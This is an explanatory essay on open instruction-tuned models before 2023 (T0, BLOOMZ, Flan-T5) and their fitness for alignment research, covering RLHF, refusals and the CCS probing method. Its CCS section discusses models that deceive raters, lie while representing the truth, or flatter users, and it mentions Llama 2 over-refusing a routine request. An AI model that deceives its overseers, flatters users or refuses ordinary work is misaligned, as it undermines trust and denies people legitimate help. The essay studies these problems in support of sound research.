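# Open instruction-tuned assistants before 2023: did their absence block alignment research?

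## Base models, assistants and what alignment research needed from them

A large language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Most people now encounter such models as assistants, which answer open-ended requests in full and can decline some. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its paid interface in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Outsiders could send text to either model and read the reply, but they could not download its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does.

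Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. In 2022 and early 2023, some researchers said that academics could do little of this work on assistants because no model with open weights (weights that outsiders can download, inspect and train further) behaved like InstructGPT or ChatGPT. Open models with some training to follow instructions did exist, including T0, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5. Whether they were good enough depends on what a particular research project requires from a model.

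### One prompt, three responses

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, compared the new models with GPT-3, the base model they were built on. One prompt was to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth so that everyone could see them. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. A page with one such request may well be a list of exercises, so GPT-3 was doing what it had been trained to do.

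Much larger base models also keep writing past the answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with other officeholders, an executive order on faith-based social services and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

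The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. People can write these examples from scratch, or researchers can rewrite existing language-processing benchmarks, such as reading-comprehension questions or product reviews to classify, as natural-language prompts. The second approach is called multitask prompted training. A model tuned in this way will generally treat the Moon-landing prompt as a task to carry out. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score. The right answer to such a task is often a label, a name or a short passage, so the model would probably respond with something like "Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969" (an invented example, not a recorded output),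 which is correct and relevant but wouldn't help a six-year-old.

### Three kinds of research and their requirements

The dispute about open assistants involves research on refusals, on helpfulness and on preference training.

| Research | Behaviour to observe | Weights | Preference data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A model that declines some requests | For finding the internal cause, or changing it by training | Only for some training methods | Little, unless training |
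| Helpfulness | Full attempts at open-ended requests | For training a more helpful model | Judgements of answers, to measure quality | Little, unless training |
| Preference training | Responses good enough to be worth comparing | Always | Always, in quantity | The most of the three |

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request, usually because the request looks harmful. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that an assistant asked to help build a bomb should politely refuse, and should ideally recognise the same request in disguise. Models can also refuse too much. In the Stanford lecture *Aligning Open Language Models*, Lambert recalled that Meta's Llama 2 refused to tell users how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a program. Researchers can document such behaviour through a paid interface.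 They need the weights to study which internal computations lead to a refusal, or how training adds and removes refusals, but the weights are of limited use for this if the model never refuses anything.

Even the closed assistant of early 2022 gave this work little to study. OpenAI called reliable refusal "an important open research problem". During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They told their labellers, the contractors who wrote and judged responses, to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

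Askell and colleagues define helpfulness as a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question as concisely as possible. They say a helpful assistant also asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one from a user who wants to build a website in assembly language. Research on this needs a model that attempts whatever people ask, someone to judge the attempts, and realistic requests. Realistic requests could be hard to get. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers of the plain GPT-3 models seldom phrased their inputs as instructions.

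Preference training means training a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT set the pattern. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the whole set runs to something like 200,000 comparisons at the least. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, training on each pair minimises

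−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the response the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The quantity is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival. In the last step an algorithm called PPO adjusts the SFT model to produce responses with a high value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model, to stop it from producing odd text that the reward model overrates.

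Preference training needs many human comparisons because the judgements are noisy. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Training also uses four networks together: the model itself, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward. OpenAI put the compute and data for all this at under 2% of what pretraining GPT-3 had used. That was a small addition for OpenAI, which already had GPT-3, but it was of little help to a group with no comparable base model. However, the procedure starts from a base model and produces the assistant, so the lack of an open assistant cannot by itself have ruled out preference training.

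### The claim of blockage and its rivals

The best-known statement of the claim dates from March 2023, when Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford announced in *Alpaca* an assistant they had made cheaply from Meta's base model LLaMA. They wrote that academics had found it difficult to study instruction-following models because "no easily accessible model" came close in capabilities to text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model of the InstructGPT type. CarperAI, a lab within the open research collective EleutherAI, had made a related complaint in October 2022 when it announced plans for an open model of its own. It said that models like InstructGPT were either behind paid interfaces or unreleased, "limiting their value to most academics".

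Taori and colleagues claimed that no accessible model came close to text-davinci-003 in capability. That could be true even though T0, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5 were open, instruction-tuned and free to download. CarperAI's complaint was about access, and it would have applied to a closed model of any quality. Neither group mentioned refusals in making its case. Taori and colleagues were concerned with falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic language, and hoped that their release would allow "controlled scientific studies". Both groups were also announcing something meant to fill the gap, so they had a reason to describe it as wide.

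One rival view is that usable models and code already existed, but few people used them. Six weeks before Alpaca, Shayne Longpre, posting as ShayneRedford (2023), named Flan-T5 as the best completely public competitor to ChatGPT. In his team's tests, the 3-billion-parameter version beat every other public model they tried, including the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, likewise credited LLaMA and Flan-T5 with many of the basic capabilities of commercial models, though they performed less well. CarperAI had also released trlX, code for RLHF on models with billions of parameters, the week before it made its complaint.

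The further claim that academics neglected the models they had seems to have no prominent advocate, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Much alignment research studies how a method changes a model, and researchers can measure such changes on a modest model. On that reasoning, a shortage of papers before 2023 would suggest a lack of interest, which ChatGPT then reversed. The argument is weakest for refusals, because there has to be some behaviour to change. Longpre's ranking is of little help there because it is based on academic benchmarks, the kind of task Flan-T5 was trained on.

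The other rival view is that alignment research was short of something an open assistant would not have provided. The usual candidates are preference data, computing power and strong base models.

The most widely shared argument is that alignment research needed open preference data. Lambert, who built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release, writes that doubt about RLHF lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Longpre, who took the other side of the argument about models, also remarked that RLHF data is expensive to collect and less publicly available. *On the importance of open sourcing reward models*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release, urged companies to publish their reward models and the datasets behind them so that many more people could look for ways the reward models fail. Its author was undecided about releasing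 the largest language models.

It is harder to argue that computing power was the main limit, at least for supervised fine-tuning. CarperAI said that few organisations had the resources and expertise to build a large model of this kind. But *Dolly Replication* describes someone fine-tuning GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, on Alpaca's examples in six hours on a workstation with two graphics processors. RLHF needs more computing power, for the reasons given above.

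Holders of this view disagree about how much base models matter. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, varying the amount of data and the base model. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the models trained on broad conversational data did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Larger base models steadily improved results. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that weak base models were the biggest limitation of open models, and that the way forward was to build better ones. Conover, Hayes and colleagues at the software company Databricks drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Hello Dolly* (2023). They tuned the two-year-old GPT-J on Alpaca's data, found that it began to write letters and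 advertisements on request, and suggested that much of ChatGPT's advantage might come from instruction data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) found that the best open model in any given evaluation reached on average 87% of ChatGPT's performance, and concluded that closing the gap would take both better base models and better data.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Databricks looked at whether a model attempts the request, and an old base model does so after a little tuning. The Berkeley group looked at whether the answer is correct, which tuning hardly improved. One of their examples is a fluent but completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning algorithm. A weak base model may be good enough for studying when a model complies or declines, but its weakness affects every result in research on the quality of its help.

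The two views also lead to different expectations about 2023, when Alpaca made assistants cheap but left human comparisons as expensive as before. If the missing assistant was the obstacle, studies of refusals and helpfulness should have multiplied soon after Alpaca. If the comparisons were the obstacle, preference training should have lagged until somebody found a cheaper source of them. Both views can be true of different research. The timing is imperfect evidence because ChatGPT drew new people into the field in the same months.

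### Prompting a base model into an assistant

A researcher with a base model and no tuning data could also use a prompt to get assistant-like answers without changing the weights. A base model continues documents, so if the document contains several exchanges between a person and a capable assistant and ends with a new question, a good answer is a likely continuation.

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried this in December 2021 on their own base models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations and ran to 4,600 words. Two of them wrote it before any of the evaluations existed, and they did little to optimise it. The assistant in the prompt is polite, helpful and accurate, and never refuses a request. The prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, and they did better on the harm questions in a set of about 200 hand-written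 comparisons. So a base model can show something close to refusal without an example of refusal in its prompt. The comparisons are weaker evidence than a conversation would be, because they test which of two ready-made responses a model favours, and a model that favours the safe response might not produce it unaided.

The method worked better on larger models. On Python programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. The larger reductions in toxic text also appeared only at around 12 billion parameters, twice as many as GPT-J has. The prompt's length was another problem for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment on open models. It was some 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Anthropic's models could process 8,192 tokens at once, but GPT-J can process only 2,048. A prompt with a single conversation would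 fit, but Askell and colleagues found that it seemed to do worse when people compared responses. They also described "context distillation", which trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gives with it. This frees the space the prompt would take up but slightly lowers quality. People preferred the fully prompted model about 53% of the time.

They did not expect prompting to be enough. A prompted model imitates a helpful character, and it can also imitate having abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight.

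The InstructGPT paper gave the first good measure of how far a prompted base model still fell short of an instruction-tuned one. Labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 ± 3% of the time when GPT-3 had no prompt, and 71 ± 4% when it had a few-shot prompt, one that opens with worked examples. The prompt therefore roughly doubled the share of comparisons that GPT-3 won, from about 15% to 29%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the reward model was used to pick the best, so a longer search might have found a better one. The test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Even so, prompting brought GPT-3 to about the level it reached after tuning on the T0 and FLAN benchmark collections.

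Later papers reached different conclusions about how well prompting can replace tuning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt with a system message and as few as three carefully styled examples, and reported that it could align base models effectively without tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models and found that in most cases the tuned versions still did better. With URIAL, the base model of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and 5.04 on the follow-ups, so prompted base models are evidently worse at continuing a conversation than at starting one. These base models were also stronger than any that an academic could download in 2022.

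A researcher that year could prompt a large enough base model to act as a rough assistant for studying helpfulness. Prompting was less useful for studying refusals, because what the model refused would depend heavily on the character the researcher had just written. A prompted model could also supply responses for preference training. Anthropic's interface showed people two responses from a prompted model and recorded which one they chose. Anyone with a large base model could have set up the same thing, though they would still have had to pay people to make the choices.

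## T0 and BLOOMZ: models trained on prompted benchmark tasks

T0 came out in October 2021, three months before OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model. It came from BigScience, a year-long open research project started by Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face and joined by 600 researchers from 50 countries. The T0 team wanted to understand why GPT-3 could attempt tasks it had not been trained to do, rather than to build an assistant. A common explanation was that web text implicitly contains many tasks, such as pages of trivia questions with their answers, so a base model practises them while it learns to predict text. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked whether training a much smaller model on such tasks explicitly would give it the same ability.

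### From benchmark to prompt

The team sorted 62 English datasets into 12 tasks, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and several kinds of question answering. It kept four tasks out of T0's training to test the model on later: natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another), coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. The 62 datasets include this test material, and T0 itself trained on 39 of the 62. Two variants, T0+ and T0++, trained on 49 and 55.

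Each dataset then needed templates to turn a labelled example into a prompt and a target. In natural language inference, an example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which is 0 if the hypothesis follows from the premise, 1 if the premise leaves the matter open, and 2 if the premise contradicts it. In an invented example, the premise is "the library closes at noon on Saturdays", the hypothesis is "the library is open on Saturday evenings" and the label is 2. One of the team's input templates is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and filling in the two statements produces a question in more or less ordinary English. The target template looks up the label in the list "yes, maybe, no", counting from 0, and returns "no". The model should answer the question with that word.

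The team used this template only to test T0, because natural language inference was one of the four tasks they held out of training. T0's training prompts worked the same way. In one, the writer poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. To get this sort of variety, the team put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions responded. Some prompts reversed a task, for instance by giving the model a summary and asking for the document. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts or P3, contained 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

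Sanh and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter T5 as their base model. T5 had learned to fill gaps in text, which prepared it poorly for answering prompts, so they chose a version trained further on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction. T5 reads the input with one component and writes the output with another, and the multitask prompted training taught it only to write the target outputs. The team cut off targets at 256 tokens. A full training run took 27 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Sanh and colleagues guessed that dozens of organisations had the resources to repeat the work, and they also released a 3-billion-parameter version for groups with less computing power.

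Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the team counted the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from the held-out tasks, though GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters. The two exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, which amount to finishing a sentence. On HellaSwag, removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median accuracy from 34% to 58%.

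T0 also seemed to depend less than GPT-3 on the exact wording of a prompt. Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of one inference test on GPT-3. The wording OpenAI had published scored 59%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to chance on a question with two possible answers. They tested GPT-3 this way on only one dataset, so they were cautious about the difference. In separate experiments, training on more prompts per dataset raised T0's typical score and usually narrowed the spread between wordings.

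These results show that a fairly small open model could recognise a new task from its description, which is part of what an assistant does. However, the model only had to rank the permitted answers, so high scores on all 11 datasets don't show that it could write a useful letter.

### What the missing datasets mean for refusals

Sanh and colleagues left datasets with potentially harmful content out of the P3 collection to avoid training the model to produce such material. They mention two of the exclusions, a set of Twitter posts and a set of hate speech from a white supremacist forum.

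These exclusions probably had little to do with T0 never learning to refuse. A hate-speech dataset in P3 form would have trained the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a post was hateful. That might have improved T0's ability to recognise hateful text, but it would not have shown the model a request that it ought to decline. P3's format is the larger obstacle, because its templates turn each example into a task with an answer, which the model is trained to supply.

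The resulting model was compliant but not safe. When the team asked T0++ whether the Earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, it answered "yes" to both. It completed "This man works as a" with "Architect" and "This woman works as a" with "Nanny". Researchers could collect failures like these, but they could not use T0 to study why a model refuses one request and accepts another, or how a disguised request gets past a refusal.

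T0 could still have served as a starting point. A group studying how training creates refusals could have trained T0 further on a few thousand examples of refusals, which it would have had to write itself, and compared the two versions. Since T0 did not already refuse requests, any refusals would have come from the new data. T0's very short answers would have made it harder to judge whether a refusal was polite or well explained.

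### BLOOMZ and its short answers

In November 2022 BigScience released a much larger family of models. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied multitask prompted training to BLOOM, a set of multilingual base models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and called the results BLOOMZ. They also trained mT5, a multilingual variant of T5, in the same way to make mT0.

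The training data extended P3 with 30 multilingual datasets and new kinds of task, including translation and programming. It covered 46 languages, with English making up 39%. The BLOOM models trained on 13 billion tokens of it, compared with about 350 billion in pretraining. As with T0, they were trained to produce only the targets, not the prompts.

The targets varied from a single token to several hundred, and the team had to decide how much each should count. It divided each token's contribution by the length of the target, so the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for a target of n tokens was

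(1/n) × Σ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the target, and the sum runs over all n tokens. Without the division, a 200-token translation would influence training about 200 times as much as a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question. With it, the two count equally.

BLOOMZ did far better than BLOOM on tasks that neither had been trained on, where BLOOM's average was close to guessing. It also improved in languages that made up only a tiny share of BLOOM's original data. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ, which was useful for academics because the larger model is too big for an ordinary workstation. At two bytes per parameter, storing its weights takes about 350 gigabytes of memory.

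The results were worse when the model had to write. Muennighoff and colleagues found that its accuracy on questions with fixed answers kept rising during training, while the quality of its translations and summaries jumped at the start and then declined. BLOOMZ also did worse than BLOOM on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can complete a Python function from a description. BLOOMZ solved 12.1% of the problems with a single attempt, while BLOOM solved 15.5%. A version trained only on P3, which contains no code, solved 6.1%. BLOOMZ's programs used 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's.

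Muennighoff and colleagues attributed the short answers to short training targets. Most of the tasks call for a single sentence or less, so a model trained on billions of such tokens learns to stop early. Weighting short and long targets equally probably added to this, although the team did not put it that way. Giving long tasks more weight, adding more of them, or ending training sooner made the answers longer and slightly better.

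The most effective remedy for BLOOMZ's short answers required no training. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token, and the team ignored that token until the answer reached a chosen length. On a translation task, this raised the score by 9 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. So BLOOMZ could still write longer answers, but fine-tuning had mostly trained it to write short ones. However, someone has to choose the minimum length, and the right length depends on the request.

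BLOOMZ had other faults that an assistant's users would notice. If a user asked for the English of "Je t'aime" and left off the final full stop, the model might add more French before translating, much as a base model would. In another example, mT0 answered a request for an explanation with a question.

The short answers also limited preference training. People can usefully compare two letters or two explanations because one may be better than the other in several ways. If the two responses are "yes" and "no", a comparison shows only which is right, and the benchmark's label already records that. Summaries were an exception. T0's training data included five summarisation datasets, and OpenAI had applied RLHF to summaries before it made InstructGPT. A group with comparison data could reasonably have started with summaries, though it would not have been studying general assistance.

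### T0's data in a model the size of GPT-3

T0's limits could have come from its size or from its training data. An experiment in the InstructGPT paper helps to separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the T0++ data, and another on a similar number from FLAN, Google's comparable collection of prompted benchmarks. From each training run they kept the version that their reward model scored highest, which should have helped both models when OpenAI's labellers judged their outputs.

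Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the T0-trained model 79 ± 4% of the time, and to those of the FLAN-trained model 78 ± 4% of the time. All three models had 175 billion parameters, so T0's small size cannot explain the result.

InstructGPT had also gone through preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The SFT model is a better comparison because it too had learned only by imitating examples. The T0-trained model won 26.8 ± 2% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the FLAN-trained model won 29.8 ± 2%. Ouyang and colleagues call these models "slightly worse" than the SFT model, but they lost about seven times in ten. The SFT model's demonstrations had produced the more helpful model, even though the set was some 75 times smaller than the benchmark data.

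OpenAI gave two reasons. First, benchmarks are biased towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of the requests in OpenAI's data, while open-ended generation and brainstorming, such as writing a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, made up about 57%. Second, it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of people's requests.

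Both explanations are plausible, and BLOOMZ's short answers fit the first one well. But the test favoured InstructGPT, because it and the SFT model had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. OpenAI never split one customer's prompts between the training and test sets, so a model could not succeed by memory, but the kinds of request were still familiar. The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Labellers had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone.

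Customers who mainly wanted to sort documents or extract names from them might have ranked the models differently. The experiment also did not test the T0 that people could download, which was smaller and had a different design. Still, 57% is a large share, and a moderate change in the mix of requests would probably not have reversed such a lopsided result.

For research on helpfulness, this is strong evidence that T0 and its relatives were poor substitutes for InstructGPT. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which puts the SFT model about midway between InstructGPT and the T0-trained model. Written demonstrations therefore accounted for roughly half of the difference, before any reinforcement learning, so part of what was missing looks fairly ordinary. An academic group could not have matched GPT-3, but it could have paid people to write demonstrations and trained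 an open base model on them. That would have been expensive, and OpenAI did not publish the experiment showing how much it would help until early 2022.

### A study of social bias

Researchers, including the T0 team itself, used T0 for work on safety. In one of the team's tests, T0 had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. On the harder half of the questions, its average accuracy was 68% when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype and 62% when it went against one.

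In May 2022, Akyürek, Paik and colleagues tested whether the form of a prompt changes how biased the answer is (*On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*). They chose T0 because it was open and performed about as well as FLAN, which had 137 billion parameters. Their experiments used T0++.

Akyürek and colleagues wrote pairs of premises and claims covering 16 stereotypes about gender, race and religion. One premise is that men outnumber women in many surgical specialties, and the stereotyped claim paired with it is that patients would prefer male surgeons because of their expertise. The premise neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the only correct response is neutral. The researchers presented each pair both as a question about the premise and as natural language inference. T0++ had been trained on the first form but not the second.

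They scored the answers from −100 (the model always reverses the stereotype) to 100 (it always follows it), with 0 meaning no lean either way. T0++ averaged 19.4 on the questions and 6.8 on the inference form. If it never gave a neutral answer, about 60% and 53% of its answers followed the stereotype. The score was higher on the questions for 13 of the 16 stereotypes. For the one about surgeons, the scores were 21.6 and −0.3. Reworded questions averaged 20.0, so memorised prompts were not the cause.

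Akyürek and colleagues suggest that models show more bias when a prompt takes a form familiar from training. They may be right, but they compared only two forms, and these differ in more than familiarity. Questions may also push a model harder to pick somebody. Their observation that T0++ almost never gave a neutral answer is more useful for studying refusals, because declining to judge a person without evidence is about the mildest kind of refusal.

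The study needed only the model's outputs, which the team collected through an interface that Hugging Face ran. In principle, the team could have run the same tests on InstructGPT. Because T0 was open, other people could repeat the work on exactly the same model and check what it had seen in training, which the argument about familiar forms depends on.

BLOOMZ appeared less than two months before the end of 2022, which left little time to publish a study of it that year.

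### Looking for knowledge inside T0 and other open models

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, a group mainly at Berkeley, published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which depended on open weights. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. They worried that a model trained to please human raters may learn to write errors that the raters can't detect. If the model still represents the truth internally, researchers might be able to read it from there.

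Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A paid interface that returns only text does not provide these. CCS starts with yes-or-no questions that need no labels, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers turn each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and record the activations for both. The two statements differ in their answer and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

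They then train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn an activation into a probability p that the statement is true. With no labels to learn from, the probe instead minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises low confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 for "Yes" in the first case. The training does not establish whether a high or a low value means "true", so Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings and reported the better score.

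They tested six models on ten datasets, using prompts taken or adapted from P3. The table compares CCS with the models' own answers, corrected for any overall bias towards one answer. The last column shows results for a probe trained on the correct labels, which indicates how much the activations could reveal at best.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
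| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its training data included nine of the ten datasets, even some of the test questions. This made T0's own answers unusually good, so CCS looked poor by comparison. Any researcher who wanted to use T0 would have faced this problem, because multitask prompted training uses the same public benchmarks that academics generally use to test models.

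The method did not depend on instruction tuning either. T5 gained the most, and GPT-J, a base model, gained nearly 6 points. T0's main contribution to the study was probably its prompts.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models give false answers by putting a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one in which Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. Most models were hardly affected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, an open question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have represented true answers while it gave false ones, but the passage may only have confused it, since the researchers noted that correct answers in the opening passage had a similar effect. CCS also lost accuracy when they took the activations from the part of the model that generates the output.

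### Later criticism of the method

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS does not find knowledge at all. They began with a short proof. Questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, however arbitrary, with h equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If a probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero. A probe that detects whether a question contains an even number of letters could therefore score as well as one that detects truth.

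The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a simple probe can represent them or that training will find them. The team ran experiments to address that gap. In one, using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, they added "Banana" to the end of a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS had distinguished positive from negative reviews well on ordinary prompts. With the extra words, its accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" every time.

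No real dataset looks like that, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural setup. Each prompt said that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. CCS then learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's views once, in general terms, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the topic those views affected. The same pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned Flan-T5, although the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times to make the effect as clear.

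This objection is serious because researchers would want to distinguish a model's own knowledge from its representation of what some person believes. An assistant that has learned to flatter its users must represent what they think, and CCS might detect that representation.

An early sign of the problem appeared in Burns and colleagues' own results. A much simpler method, which takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, averaged 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Apparently, most of the accuracy came from how the pairs were constructed, and the consistency requirement added little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but that the next most prominent need not be truth. It proposes grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each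 one to remove other distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports the more basic problem that CCS does not reliably find a good solution on every dataset.

The original accuracy figures still hold for the prompts that Burns and colleagues used. The later work undermines the inference that a probe with a low loss must be detecting the model's knowledge. Outsiders could discover this partly because most of the models were open. Farquhar and colleagues repeated their tests on T5, one of the six original models, and anyone with the weights could have done the same.

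None of this work needed a model that refuses requests, writes long answers or has had preference training. Such a model might have helped with one part of the original plan. Burns and colleagues wrote that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no existing set-up for doing so. An open assistant trained with human feedback would have been an obvious candidate, since it was the kind of model they were worried about. But they would first have had to show that it represented some of its false answers as false, and in 2022 the tool for showing that was CCS, the method they were trying to test.

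## Flan-T5: an open model tuned on 1,836 tasks

T0 and BLOOMZ belonged to a longer series of instruction-tuned models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 collections of instruction data that research groups published between May 2020 and December 2022, and records whether the public could download the models trained on them. Its task counts differ slightly from some groups' own figures because the groups defined a task differently.

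| Released | Model | Tasks | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA | 46 | Yes |
| April 2021 | BART-CrossFit | 159 | No |
| April 2021 | BART tuned on Natural Instructions | 61 | No |
| September 2021 | Flan-LaMDA | 62 | No |
| October 2021 | T0 | 62 | Yes |
| October 2021 | MetaICL | 142 | Yes |
| November 2021 | ExT5 | 107 | No |
| April 2022 | Tk-Instruct | 1,613 | Yes |
| October 2022 | GLM-130B | 77 | Yes |
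| October 2022 | Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM | 1,836 | Flan-T5 only |
| November 2022 | BLOOMZ and mT0 | 71 | Yes |
| December 2022 | T5 tuned on Unnatural Instructions | 117 | No |
| December 2022 | GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct | Unknown | No |
| December 2022 | OPT-IML | 2,207 | Yes |

Eight of the 14 collections led to at least one open model, so open instruction-tuned models existed before Alpaca. But the instruction data in all eight came mainly from benchmarks, and none of those open models had gone through preference training.

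One of them, Tk-Instruct, had even beaten InstructGPT on one set of tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered tasks from 88 contributors. Each task had a written definition, averaging 57 words, and most had examples of right and wrong answers. The team made Tk-Instruct by training the 11-billion-parameter T5 on part of the collection, then tested it on 119 English tasks of kinds absent from its training data. It outscored InstructGPT, which is 16 times larger, by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. But the test tasks came in the same format as Tk-Instruct's training data, and InstructGPT had not been trained on that format.

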